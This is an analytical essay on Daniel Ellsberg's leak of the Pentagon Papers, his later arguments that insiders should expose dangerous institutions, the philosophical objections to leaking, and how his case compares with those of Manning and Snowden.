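# Daniel Ellsberg on whistleblowing as a check on dangerous institutions

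## What did Ellsberg disclose, and what came of it?

Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023) was an American defence analyst who copied a top-secret history of the Vietnam War and, in 1971, gave most of it to newspapers. The history, soon known as the Pentagon Papers, ran to 7,000 pages and covered US decisions on Vietnam from 1945 to 1968. Federal prosecutors charged Ellsberg with crimes carrying up to 115 years in prison. A judge dismissed the case in 1973, and Ellsberg spent the next fifty years urging other officials to do what he had done, but earlier than he did.

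Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to people outside the organisation or to an authority that can act on it. Ellsberg constantly draws on his own experience to argue for it, so both the flattering and unflattering details of that experience matter.

### A keeper of secrets

Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that did research for the US Air Force, for the summer of 1958 and then permanently in 1959. Analysts there believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and might attack by surprise. Ellsberg told the radio programme Fresh Air, in *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War* (2017), that he worked perhaps 70-hour weeks on preventing such an attack. Under President Kennedy he drafted plans for nuclear war. In August 1964 he moved to the Pentagon as special assistant to John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence. His main duty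 there, according to Air Force Magazine (2007), was to screen everything that came in on Vietnam. He then spent two years in Vietnam for the State Department. After returning in 1967, he worked for several months on the secret history, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had commissioned. He went back to RAND in 1968.

All of these jobs depended on access to classified information, which is government information that may lawfully go only to people who are both cleared and authorised to see it. Anthony Russo, a friend of Ellsberg's at RAND, held a top-secret clearance but was not authorised to know that Ellsberg had a certain Vietnam study in his office safe. Russo asked several times whether Ellsberg knew anyone with access to the study, so Ellsberg told him no.

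Officials also sign secrecy agreements as a condition of a job or of access to classified information. In *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, Ellsberg described the ones he signed as blanket promises, with no stated exception for evidence of crimes or of lies to Congress. An official who breaks one usually loses their clearance, and with it their career. Prison is less certain, because the United States has no general law against disclosing classified information. Prosecutors rely instead on the Espionage Act of 1917, parts of which punish giving information about national defence to people not entitled to receive it. By Ellsberg's count, he and Russo were the first people prosecuted for a leak to the public.

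### August 1964

Ellsberg's first full day at the Pentagon was 4 August 1964. That morning a courier handed him a cable from Captain John Herrick, who commanded two American destroyers in the Tonkin Gulf, off North Vietnam. Herrick reported that he was under torpedo attack. North Vietnamese boats had certainly attacked one of the ships, the *Maddox*, two days earlier. For two hours the cables described a second battle, in the dark, with more than twenty torpedoes in the water. An hour after the cables stopped, Herrick sent another: "Review of action makes many reported contacts and torpedoes fired appear doubtful." He suggested a complete evaluation before anyone acted. President Johnson went on television that night to announce air strikes.

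Ellsberg later set the official assurances against what he learned at his desk, that night or within days, in the *Excerpt from Ellsberg's Memoir, Secrets* (2003):

| What officials told the public | What Ellsberg knew |
|---|---|
| The evidence of a second attack was "unequivocal" | Herrick himself doubted most of the torpedo reports |
| The ships were on routine patrol in international waters | They were on an intelligence mission, and the *Maddox* had often gone within eight miles of the coast to make North Vietnam switch on its defence radar |
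| The attack was "unprovoked" | Boats under American control had shelled two North Vietnamese islands on the night of 30–31 July |
| The United States wanted no wider war | Johnson was using a Canadian diplomat to threaten Hanoi with one, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a list of 94 bombing targets |

On 7 August Congress authorised the president to take "all necessary measures" in the region. The House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2. Senator William Fulbright, who managed the resolution, assured doubtful colleagues that the administration had no plan to use it to change the American role in the war. Fulbright believed this, but Ellsberg, who was reading transcripts of the secret testimony to Congress and had seen the file on the threats to Hanoi, knew it was wrong.

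Ellsberg wrote this memoir decades later and had a case to make, but other evidence supports its main points. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted a classified cable in which Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the first clash "directly related" to North Vietnam's resistance to the raids. The newspaper described the raiders as South Vietnamese sailors with American training and boats, whereas Ellsberg insisted that the operations were American throughout. The historian John Prados (2004), in *40th Anniversary of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident*, judged that Johnson used the incident as a pretext for the resolution. On 4 August, Ellsberg thought some second attack had probably taken place, and he became sure only years later that none had. But he knew at once that officials were claiming a certainty they did not have.

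Ellsberg told nobody outside the government. He later said he was one of the officials who "could and should have" taken documents to Congress in 1964 and 1965, when doing so might have averted the war.

### From the safe to the Senate

In 1969 Ellsberg read the full study and found that one president after another had been pessimistic in private, then escalated the war, then deceived the public. Reading it ended his wish to be one of what he called "the President's men", but he credited young men who were refusing the draft with making him willing to go to prison. One of them was Randy Kehler, whom he heard speak in August 1969, shortly before Kehler went to jail. Ellsberg told Fresh Air that there would have been "no Pentagon Papers" without the draft resisters.

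Russo, who had left RAND by then, pushed Ellsberg to act. When Ellsberg mentioned a study full of high-level lying, Russo answered, "You ought to put that out." In *Nuclear Hero's "Crime" Was Making Us Safer*, Ellsberg dated this exchange to late September. They began copying the study in October, working at night, one page at a time, on a photocopier in a small advertising office. Ellsberg's 13-year-old son helped once, and his 10-year-old daughter cut the words "top secret" off the pages with scissors. Ellsberg expected to be in prison soon and wanted his children to have seen him copying the study calmly.

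Ellsberg first tried to make the study public through Congress. In November 1969 he began giving it to Fulbright, who by then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the war. More than a year later Fulbright had still held no hearings on it. Ellsberg recalled in *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress* that one obstacle was a fear on Fulbright's staff that the executive branch would stop sending the Senate classified material. Fulbright also doubted that the papers mattered, asking, "Isn't it after all only history?" Ellsberg replied that no single page would attract much attention, that the pattern was what mattered, and that a reader needed perhaps a thousand pages to feel its force. In January 1971 Senator George McGovern, who was running for president, promised to read the study into the record, but he withdrew the offer after thinking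 about it for a week.

### Publication

Ellsberg turned to Neil Sheehan, a *New York Times* reporter. The Intercept (2023) reported, based on a 1971 legal memo, that Sheehan secretly copied the papers after promising Ellsberg that he would not. The newspaper then kept Ellsberg uninformed for about three months, so he had little say over when the papers came out, though he had decided that they should.

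The first instalment appeared on 13 June 1971. After the third, the Justice Department won a court order stopping the series, the first time a federal court had stopped an American newspaper from publishing in this way. Ellsberg went into hiding in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and sent a set to the *Washington Post*. When a court stopped the *Post* as well, friends carried further portions to one newspaper after another while the FBI searched for him. In all he supplied the *Times*, the *Post* and 17 other papers. In *Going Underground*, Ellsberg explained that the purpose was to get the contents out before a ruling could suppress them, and to show the judges that suppression was no longer possible. On 28 June he surrendered and publicly took responsibility. The next night Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska read from another set at a hastily called subcommittee hearing, then handed bundles of it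 to reporters.

The set Ellsberg copied for release contained 43 of the study's 47 volumes, and about 4,000 pages went to the press. The four volumes he kept from the newspapers recorded the Johnson administration's secret peace feelers to North Vietnam. Prados (2011), in *Complete Pentagon Papers at Last!*, described them as "deemed too sensitive even to leak in 1971", when the war and the negotiations were both still going on. Fulbright had received them, however, since Ellsberg drew a line between what Congress should see and what the public should see.

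On 30 June the Supreme Court lifted the injunctions by six votes to three, because the government had not met the heavy burden that the First Amendment places on anyone who asks a court to prevent publication. The ruling concerned only blocking publication in advance, and left open whether the government could prosecute a newspaper afterwards. It gave the source no protection.

### A trial without a verdict

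Ellsberg faced twelve felony counts, under the Espionage Act and for theft and conspiracy, and Russo faced three. In May 1973, after more than four months in court and just before closing arguments, Judge William Matthew Byrne dismissed every charge because of government misconduct. He did so "with prejudice", which barred a second trial. Men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's former psychoanalyst to look for damaging material, and the government had tapped Ellsberg's phone.

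So no jury ever decided whether releasing the papers was a crime. Looking back, Ellsberg put his chance of escaping the twelve counts at "close to zero", according to Norman Solomon's *Daniel Ellsberg's Moral Acuity Is More Necessary Than Ever* (2024). The law was less clear than that suggests. The legal scholar Melville Nimmer argued in 1974 that the statutes did not cover what Ellsberg had done, or were unconstitutional if they did. Ellsberg conceded that later court rulings had made this argument much harder to maintain.

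Ellsberg also drew a stronger conclusion from the trial than it supports. He wrote that prosecutors spent two years searching the papers and never found a line that could convince a judge or jury of harm to national security. He therefore put the share that still deserved classification in 1971 at "exactly 0". The National Security Archive (2011), a research institute at George Washington University, independently reached a similar view when it checked the government's secrecy claims against the text and found them "exceedingly thin even in 1971". But the case collapsed before the verdict, which makes it a poor test of harm. The lack of proven harm also reflects Ellsberg's own care. He held back the negotiating volumes. He also made the *Post* agree not to print the transmission times and message numbers of cables, because critics were already alleging that publication had compromised American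 codes.

### What the papers changed

The disclosure did not stop the war. American bombing continued, Nixon won re-election by a landslide in 1972, and the last US combat troops left Vietnam in March 1973 under a peace agreement.

Ellsberg claimed an indirect effect, and his short chronology, *Pentagon Papers*, sets out the steps. The study ended in 1968, before Nixon took office, so it embarrassed mainly his predecessors. But Ellsberg had also given a Republican senator, Charles Mathias, a secret review of Vietnam policy from Nixon's National Security Council. Nixon wrongly concluded that Ellsberg held more documents from his administration, including plans for escalation and nuclear threats. The White House set up a unit, the "plumbers", which burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychoanalyst in September 1971. Members of the group then organised the break-in at the Democratic Party's Watergate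 offices in June 1972. Exposure of these crimes sent several aides to prison and contributed to Nixon's resignation in 1974. Meanwhile, in 1973, Congress was no longer afraid of the president and cut off money for further combat, and the war ended in 1975 without American forces returning.

The steps from the leak to the burglary to Watergate are well documented. The link between Watergate and the funding vote is weaker, since the troops were already home and most Americans had been telling pollsters for years that the war was a mistake. Luck also played a large part, and nobody deciding whether to leak could have planned on these events. Ellsberg told Smithsonian Magazine that if his lawyers had known of the burglary from the start, the White House would have had to shut the plumbers down, and the Watergate break-in might never have happened.

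In *The Pentagon Papers*, Freedom of the Press Foundation, which Ellsberg helped to found, calls the leak a watershed that led to the Supreme Court ruling, the plumbers and Nixon's fall. Prados gives more of the credit to Nixon, whose attempt to suppress the study, he argues, made it one of the century's significant political documents. Ellsberg similarly recalled that television almost ignored the first instalment, then gave the story half of each evening's news once the government went to court. H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, told the president that ordinary people would find the contents gobbledygook but would still conclude that they could not trust the government.

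By 2021, Ellsberg himself had become less hopeful. He told Solomon that showing Americans the human cost of their wars could help but was "very far from being a guarantee that anything will change" (*Daniel Ellsberg Wanted Americans to See the Truth About War*, 2023).

### The nuclear papers

Nixon was wrong about which secrets Ellsberg had, but Ellsberg did have nuclear secrets. In the same months that he photocopied the Vietnam study, he also copied his papers and notes on nuclear war planning, which probably ran to more pages than the study.

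That work had alarmed him more than anything in Vietnam. He had found that President Eisenhower had delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons to regional commanders, in case they lost contact with Washington. The commander of an air base in South Korea told him that he would send his planes up on his own judgement if he thought they were in danger. Once pilots received an authenticated order to attack, there was no procedure for calling them back. The Joint Chiefs themselves estimated that an American first strike would kill about 600 million people, 100 million of them in allied countries.

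Ellsberg told Fresh Air that he had always considered the nuclear documents more important than the Pentagon Papers. He released the Vietnam study first because bombs were falling there. Undark's review of his book *The Doomsday Machine* noted that he called this choice a "tactical judgment". He planned to release the nuclear documents after his trial and gave them to his brother Harry, who hid them in a compost heap. When the FBI came poking at the heap, Harry moved them to a rubbish dump, under an old iron stove. In the summer of 1971, Tropical Storm Doria scattered the dump down a hillside. Harry searched for the documents for about two years, once with a mechanical digger, but didn't find them.

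The story of the lost box rests largely on Ellsberg's word, and nobody can now check what the box contained. When he published *The Doomsday Machine* in 2017, he had to rely on memory and on records that the government had since declassified.

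## Why did Ellsberg think dangerous institutions need whistleblowers?

In August 1964, Ellsberg had documents in his Pentagon safe that contradicted what officials were telling Congress. Decades later, he wrote in a Common Dreams article that "it didn't even occur to me" to release them. He tried to explain that failure in his 2010 essay *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, and developed the explanation into a general argument about why organisations can hide terrible things for so long and what insiders should do about it.

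### Why nobody tells

An organisation doing something seriously wrong nearly always has to hide it, and then lie to keep it hidden. Many people share the secret, and any of them could expose it, at least in a country with a free press, but typically, Ellsberg wrote, "No one tells." His examples were the build-up to the wars in Vietnam and Iraq, the tobacco industry, the painkiller Vioxx, the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, child abuse by Catholic priests, and the warrantless wiretapping and torture that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In each case many insiders knew, and for years almost none of them warned the authorities or the likely victims.

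Ellsberg's list shows that large groups can keep quiet for years while other people are being hurt. It doesn't show how common this silence is, because he picked scandals that stayed hidden for a long time, and a danger that somebody reports early may never become a scandal.

Ellsberg thought officials kept silent mostly because they feared for their careers. An official who talks can lose a job, a pension and perhaps a marriage. But Ellsberg doubted that this fear explained all of the silence, because insiders also treat a promise of secrecy as close to absolute. They make that promise before they know what they will learn, which ought to make it less binding than an ordinary one.

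Ellsberg saw an official's promise of secrecy as a sign of membership. Unlike an ordinary contract, which is a trade between two parties, a secrecy agreement comes with an invitation to join a select group, often after years of vetting, and being trusted becomes part of how members see themselves. Ellsberg compared this trust to a credit rating, because a person who breaks one confidence loses the trust of everyone who deals in secrets. He also compared officials' silence to omertà, the Mafia's code of silence, except that officials keep secrets from Congress, the courts and the public rather than the police. Officials who talk are ostracized rather than killed, but Ellsberg thought ostracism worked about as well. For at least fifteen years after his trial, all but two or three of his former colleagues refused to be seen in a room with him.

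Even people who admire whistleblowers avoid associating with them. In 1974 James Thomson, a former White House official who taught at Harvard, asked the incoming freshmen how many admired what Ellsberg had done, and nearly all raised their hands. When he asked how many would hire Ellsberg, very few raised their hands.

In Index on Censorship's *Daniel Ellsberg* (2021), Ellsberg said that many insiders think the public should know, but very few go on to think that nobody else will say it and so they must. He thought this further step distinguished whistleblowers from colleagues who stayed silent. According to the seminar notes in Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks*, he thought it misleading to credit whistleblowers with more conscience than those colleagues.

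Ellsberg returned to this point in his private writings for decades. His son Michael and his assistant Jan R. Thomas published a selection in 2026 as *Truth and Consequence*, and Common Dreams' *As US Attacks Iran, Daniel Ellsberg Speaks to Us Once More* quotes many of the entries. "Don't delegate conscience," he wrote in one. In another he observed that normal, competent and agreeable men do most of the world's killing, usually in obedience to lawful orders. In 1982 he wrote that what makes a massacre "doable" is a chain of command that appeals to habit, obedience and career, and leaders who are far from the killing. In 1990 he urged readers to do what is right "without knowing what the effects may be". In public he usually gave a different justification, which was that disclosure might save lives.

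The essay deals mainly with national security, where Ellsberg believed whistleblowing was rarest because revealing secrets looks like treason. But he thought the same pressures applied, to some degree, in "nearly every human group", including companies. His best corporate example was Merrell Williams, a paralegal who copied 4,000 pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The pages showed that the company had long known cigarettes were addictive and caused cancer. Ellsberg asked whether tobacco was really the only industry hiding thousands of pages whose exposure would save lives.

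### "Don't do what I did"

Ellsberg's main advice to insiders was to act before the harm. "Don't do what I did," he wrote in 2011. "Don't wait until a new war has started." Senator Wayne Morse, one of the two senators who voted against the Tonkin Gulf resolution, had told him that with his documents the resolution "would never have gotten out of committee". Ellsberg called this a heavy burden. But Morse was guessing years afterwards, and the House had passed the resolution with no votes against it.

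Ellsberg's model whistleblower was Katharine Gun, a 28-year-old linguist at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. On 31 January 2003, seven weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the US National Security Agency (NSA) sent about 100 people there a memo asking for help in eavesdropping on members of the UN Security Council. The United States and Britain wanted those members to support a resolution backing the war. Gun leaked the memo, and the *Observer* published the story before the invasion. She confessed and faced up to two years in prison, but the government dropped the charges. Ellsberg believed it did so to keep the legality of the war out of court.

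Norman Solomon, an ally of Ellsberg's, told this story in Common Dreams (2018) and credited Gun with foiling the plan. Ellsberg made the narrower claim that the leak made it impossible for some governments to vote for the resolution, so the United States gave up on it and invaded anyway. Even if he was right about the votes, his best example of a timely leak changed the diplomacy but didn't stop the war. The case does fit his account of insiders' silence, since only one of about 100 recipients leaked the memo, though some of the others may have approved of the request.

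He also told insiders to bring documents. Other officials will deny what a whistleblower says, and the press and public tend to believe the officials, but documents are much harder to deny. In the tobacco case, Jeffrey Wigand, a former Brown & Williamson official, testified against the company, and the documents Williams had copied supported his testimony. Ellsberg thought copying documents works because it proves the case, and that colleagues regard it as the ultimate betrayal for the same reason.

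In a 2018 talk, reported in Whistleblower Network News' *Daniel Ellsberg On Whistleblowing* (2018), Ellsberg recommended staying in a job long enough to collect sufficient evidence. This is in tension with the advice to act early. Gun needed only one memo, but the deception in the Pentagon Papers emerged from a pattern across thousands of pages, and someone who waits for a pattern like that may act too late.

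Ellsberg thought officials who resigned in silence told the public nothing, and those who stayed on hoping to soften a bad policy mostly helped to carry it out. He wanted dissenters to work with Congress and the press while still in office, when they could still get current documents and point investigators to other witnesses. Congress could then hold hearings, compel testimony and cut off funding. He named Colin Powell, secretary of state before the Iraq war, as someone who could have done this. He admitted that this option was probably not "psychologically available" to such people, and that he knew of no precedent.

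Ellsberg advised against internal complaints. "Don't go through channels," he said in an interview quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Ellsberg says "We need more whistleblowing, not less"* (2019). "Go to the press and Congress directly." He acknowledged that intelligence staff had by then gained an authorised route to Congress, which he had lacked in 1969. In the same article, the National Whistleblower Center more cautiously advises people to see a lawyer first, because the protections vary by agency and case.

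Some evidence supports Ellsberg's distrust. The philosopher Candice Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, describes how Thomas Drake complained about the NSA's domestic surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and both congressional intelligence committees. He later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges just before trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Because Drake had also gone to the press, his case doesn't prove that his internal complaints led to his prosecution. But those complaints achieved little, and Delmas reports that the FBI harassed three other NSA whistleblowers who had used lawful routes.

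### How many secrets deserve to be kept?

Ellsberg estimated that governments gave insiders good reason for a disclosure on the scale of the Pentagon Papers every couple of years, or every few months counting all countries. In 2021 he told Index on Censorship that there should be one "once a year if not more often". These figures are the impressions of a well-placed reader, and he published no list of cases to check them against.

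Ellsberg also estimated that much less than 1% of classified material more than two or three years old still deserved protection. He drew on the views of William Florence, who had drafted many of the Pentagon's classification rules and testified at Ellsberg's trial. Florence thought that at most 5% of classified material met the official criteria when first classified, and that perhaps half of 1% still did after two or three years. Both men's estimates covered documents classified top secret or lower, not the more closely guarded material on intercepted communications and covert operations.

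Some independent evidence comes from a government panel that hears appeals against classification. Between 1996 and 2012, it completely overturned the agency's decision in 27% of its cases and partly overturned it in another 41%, according to *Secrets and Leaks*, Steven Aftergood's (2014) review of a book by the political theorist Rahul Sagar. So officials found too much secrecy in about two-thirds of the cases, but they upheld the agency in the other third, far more than 1%. The comparison is rough because people appeal only over documents they want. Ellsberg also would not have trusted a panel of serving officials.

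Ellsberg's boldest figure was the "exactly 0" he gave for the Pentagon Papers. It rests on a trial that ended without a verdict, and it applies at most to the volumes he chose to publish, because he kept the negotiating volumes from the newspapers. In 2011 he wrote that the Senate should have released those volumes "no later than the end of the war in 1975", which suggests that he accepted some years of secrecy for them.

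### The reforms

Ellsberg ended the essay with eleven proposals, lettered (a) to (k), and called the exercise "building castles in the air".

| Aim | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Keep fewer secrets | (a) Withhold only 1–5% of the current total for more than a few years, and release most information automatically after nearer three years than ten. (f) Fund prompt answers to freedom of information requests. (g) Limit the government's privilege to withhold "state secrets" from courts. |
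| Protect people who disclose | (b) Pass no law against leaks in general, and use only workplace penalties for most of them. (c) Protect national security staff who privately give classified information to the relevant committees of Congress. (d) Make whistleblower protection work for all federal employees. (e) Give immunity to anyone who reveals what they reasonably judge to be a crime, including to the press. |
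| Stop officials lying | (h) Prosecute officials who lie to Congress. (i) State in every secrecy agreement that it neither requires nor permits false testimony. |
| Warn officials in advance | (j) Brief them on how their oath to the Constitution may conflict with secrecy and obedience. (k) Restore the 1958 federal code of ethics, which puts moral principle and country above loyalty to persons, party or department. |

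In 1971, while visiting the draft resister Randy Kehler in prison, Ellsberg first saw the code from the last proposal on the waiting room wall. He had worked for the government for years without learning that his duty to his country came before his duty to his boss.

Ellsberg accepted that some secrets should be kept. He told Al Jazeera that national security had sometimes required secrecy, as in the Second World War. Under his proposals, it would remain a crime to leak nuclear weapons data, the names of clandestine agents or intercepted communications, unless the intercepts revealed crimes. In his 2018 talk he said that releasing some secrets could only do harm. He said each whistleblower had to use good judgement to tell which, and his critics have focused on this reliance on individual judgement.

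### Promises and judgement

The simplest objection to leaking is that the leaker promised not to. Ellsberg replied that the only oath he ever swore was to support the Constitution, and that it outranked the secrecy agreements he had signed. Delmas argues that the weight of a promise depends partly on what was promised, so a gangster's promise to conceal a murder doesn't bind him. In *Against Moral Absolutism* (2015), Sagar, a critic of leaking, agrees that the pledge doesn't settle the matter and accepts that an employee may be justified in breaking the law to expose unlawful activity. Ellsberg sometimes went further, and told Index on Censorship that young people should sign secrecy agreements with their "fingers crossed". If everyone did that, no agency could safely share even the secrets Ellsberg wanted kept.

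A harder objection concerns the whistleblower's judgement. In *Just and Unjust Leaks* (2018), the political philosopher Michael Walzer points out that officials have analysts and advisers to help them think about consequences, and colleagues watching them, while a whistleblower usually decides alone. "Is she a good worrier?" he asks, and the public has no way of knowing. Sagar adds that her mistakes may endanger other citizens.

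The problem gets worse as more people know the secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers groups of well-meaning people, any of whom can take some step alone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best, because only one person needs to overestimate its value. For example, if 100 insiders each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to leak a secret, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%.

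Ellsberg's view that insiders stay silent because they fear exile answers much of the concern about people acting alone, known as the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the paper by Bostrom and colleagues on the curse discusses his leak as a beneficial case. It also quotes their concession that the curse may have been a net benefit to humanity if other forces have strongly discouraged people from acting alone. The fear of exile is one such force, but it doesn't necessarily hold back the right people, because those who care little about colleagues or consequences will feel it least.

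Mistaken leaks also change the calculation behind Ellsberg's appeal. In 2018 he said the chance of changing policy was slim but above zero, and worth a personal sacrifice if the stakes were high enough. To use invented numbers, if a planned war would kill 100,000 people and a leak had a 1% chance of preventing it, the leak would save 1,000 lives on average, which easily outweighs one person's career or freedom.

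If some leakers are wrong about what they have found, and each mistaken leak kills 200 people on average by exposing soldiers or informants, leaking still does more good than harm as long as more than one leak in six is right. But a mistaken leak might also carry a 1% chance of a disaster as large as the war, perhaps by wrecking secret peace talks. Each mistake would then kill 1,200 people on average, and leakers would have to be right about 55% of the time. Small chances of enormous effects therefore matter to both the benefits and the harms of leaking. Nobody knows how often leakers are right, so it is important that they limit the harm their mistakes could do, as Ellsberg did when he held back the negotiating volumes.

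### Who should decide?

Critics also object that unelected officials should not overrule elected ones. Sagar argues that citizens are entitled to let their representatives keep secrets, and that a leak can take that choice away from citizens. Once the targets of a secret surveillance programme know about it, voters can't restore it, even if they would have approved of it. He concludes that a leaker, whom nobody authorised, must act modestly.

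Ellsberg's defence of leaking was strong in the case of Vietnam because the executive was deceiving Congress, which is also elected. Voters could hardly have approved a plan to widen the war when their president told them he had none. His defence is weaker when a leaker goes straight to the press, or when the relevant congressional committees already know about a programme and accept it.

Walzer partly agrees with Ellsberg. He thinks an employee should certainly expose an operation that is clearly illegal or monstrously immoral. In less clear cases, he regards whistleblowing as a moral risk that other citizens can judge only afterwards. He believes most Americans have come to think that Ellsberg did the right thing. He would still punish people who reveal state secrets, because fear of punishment makes them think hard, but he would punish them less the worse the wrong they exposed. That may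 be a fair way for the public to treat whistleblowers, but it gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to become one. Walzer also warns that leaks may only lead governments to hide their secrets better.

Sagar's book sets out conditions an insider could apply before disclosing anything. As Aftergood summarises them, the disclosure must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and be as limited as possible. It must also be made openly, though a source may stay anonymous when the wrongdoing is gross. Sagar calls this conclusion "bitter medicine" but accepts it because he thinks Congress and the courts cannot reliably uncover wrongdoing that the executive keeps secret, which is close to Ellsberg's view. In *Live and Let Leak* (2014), the journalist Jack Shafer replied that Sagar overestimates the damage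 leaks do and that his recommendations are too restrictive.

Abuse of authority is the condition that matters most for Ellsberg's argument, and Sagar's 2015 essay defines it as a violation of law. Delmas would also allow leaks about lawful policies that the public ought to know about and debate, if the leaker first tries any lawful routes that might work and takes care to limit the harm. The difference matters greatly for the secrets that frightened Ellsberg most, such as President Eisenhower's decision to let regional commanders launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. That decision was extremely dangerous, but it would be hard to show that it broke the law. An official who revealed it could meet Delmas's conditions but would probably fail Sagar's.

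## Did Ellsberg see Manning and Snowden as doing the same thing?

Ellsberg told Index on Censorship that it took 39 years for anyone to make another leak on the scale of the Pentagon Papers. In 2010 Chelsea Manning (then known as Bradley), a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 700,000 government documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. They included field reports from Afghanistan and Iraq, diplomatic cables, files on prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and a video of an American helicopter crew shooting civilians, journalists among them.

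Three years later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, met journalists in a Hong Kong hotel. His documents showed that the agency was keeping records of nearly every phone call in the United States. Snowden later recalled that prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act within days.

| | Ellsberg, 1971 | Manning, 2010 | Snowden, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 43 of the 47 volumes of a 7,000-page study | More than 700,000 documents | Thousands of files to journalists |
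| Highest secrecy level | Top secret | Secret | Above top secret |
| Who chose what to publish | Ellsberg, then newspapers | WikiLeaks and partner newspapers | Journalists |
| What happened to the source | A judge dismissed the charges | A military court imposed 35 years; Obama cut the sentence and she served seven | Asylum in Russia |

### Ellsberg's support

Ellsberg regularly called Manning "my hero", according to Freedom of the Press Foundation. In Boing Boing's *A Salute to Bradley Manning, Whistleblower*, he called her "the personification of the word whistleblower". In September 2020, he testified in London against the extradition of WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange. According to the campaign group Assange Defense (2020), he said Manning was the first person in 40 years he had seen take such a risk, and that he "felt kinship toward her".

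Ellsberg had also helped by holding a backup of Manning's files. In December 2022 he told the BBC that Assange had sent him all of them before publication in case the authorities seized the originals. In remarks quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Daniel Ellsberg Says Assange Gave Him Chelsea Manning War Logs* (2022), he said this made him "as indictable as Julian Assange". His role matters when weighing his evidence in London. In *My Statement on the Prosecution of Julian Assange* (2020), he assured the court that Assange's approach was "the exact opposite of reckless publication", but he had not yet said publicly that he had held the files himself.

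Ellsberg ranked Snowden's leak above his own. In *Edward Snowden*, a *Guardian* article he wrote days after the first stories, he said that no leak in American history had been more important. He argued that the phone-records programme violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. A secret court had approved the programme and congressional leaders knew about it, but Ellsberg thought the court deferred to the government and the intelligence committees were "thoroughly co-opted by the agencies they supposedly monitor". In May 2015 a federal appeals court gave him some support when it ruled that the law the government relied on did not authorise the programme.

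In the same article, Ellsberg accepted that there were good reasons for secrecy about intercepted communications, and said that he and Manning had therefore released nothing classified at that level. Snowden's leak doesn't fit this principle easily, because his files were largely about intercepted communications. Ellsberg made an exception for secrecy that hides unconstitutional programmes. That exception covers the files about Americans' phone records, but it doesn't obviously cover those about spying on foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect. Ellsberg also defended Snowden on the grounds that he had committed himself to withholding most of what he could have revealed.

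### The good leaker and the bad ones

By 2010 many Americans admired Ellsberg, and some of them condemned Manning and Snowden by comparison. Ellsberg resented this, and told the London court that critics had attacked him just as harshly in 1971, then ignored him for decades, and began to praise him only "to draw some contrast between us". He added, "I totally disagree with the 'good Ellsberg / bad Assange' theory."

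In April 2011, a supporter of Manning's asked President Obama at a fundraiser whether Manning had done the same thing as Ellsberg. "No, it wasn't the same thing," Obama replied, in a recording broadcast by Democracy Now! (2011). "Ellsberg's material wasn't classified in the same way." Ellsberg answered, "That's true. Mine were top secret," as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon Papers vs. WikiLeaks*. Obama also said that Manning "broke the law", before any court had tried her. Ellsberg thought this statement was reason enough to dismiss the charges, because military jurors would be reluctant to contradict their commander-in-chief.

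In the same exchange Obama made a better objection, that Manning had "dumped" the documents. Ellsberg replied in The Daily Beast (2013) that Manning had daily access to top-secret and even more sensitive material and chose to release none of it. Manning did select what to release, then, but only crudely, by classification level. At a minute per document and eight hours a day, she would have needed four years to read everything she released. Ellsberg had long argued that classification markings were a poor guide to what needed protecting. A field report marked only secret may name a villager who talked to American soldiers, while a top-secret history may embarrass only politicians.

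Ellsberg had read his study, so he could pick out four volumes to keep from the newspapers. But he told the London court that he had not blacked out a single word of the rest, not even the name of a clandestine CIA agent whose identity he knew was no secret in Vietnam. He feared that readers would suspect any cut was meant to hide a justification for the war.

WikiLeaks and its partner newspapers did most of the detailed review of Manning's files. John Goetz, who worked on them for *Der Spiegel*, testified that WikiLeaks held back some 15,000 Afghan documents. He also said it removed more names from the Iraq reports than the Defense Department had removed from versions it released. Snowden gave his files to journalists and left them to decide what to publish. The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying he could have put the documents online "en masse" himself. The charge of dumping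 therefore applies much less to him, although he too handed over far more than he could have studied closely.

Malcolm Gladwell pressed this last point in a 2016 *New Yorker* essay. He argued that Ellsberg had helped write the study he leaked, whereas Snowden was a technician who used an automated program to collect files, many of them unrelated to surveillance of Americans. Gladwell imagined a better leaker called Daniel Snowberg, an NSA analyst with a doctorate who releases only the court order on phone records. In its reply, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has worked with whistleblowers' information, rejected both his conclusion and his reasoning.

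Ellsberg had given his own answer three years earlier in a *Washington Post* article, *Snowden Made the Right Call When He Fled the U.S.* (2013). He wrote that Snowden's contribution was in his documents and depended "in no way on his reputation or estimates of his character or motives". This is a good answer about what the documents prove, but it doesn't address the harm they might do, which a leaker can hardly judge without reading them. However, Snowberg is fictional, and none of the real analysts and lawyers who understood the phone-records programme released the order. Ellsberg thought the Afghan field reports Manning leaked were so like the ones he had written in Vietnam that he "could have written a number of them".

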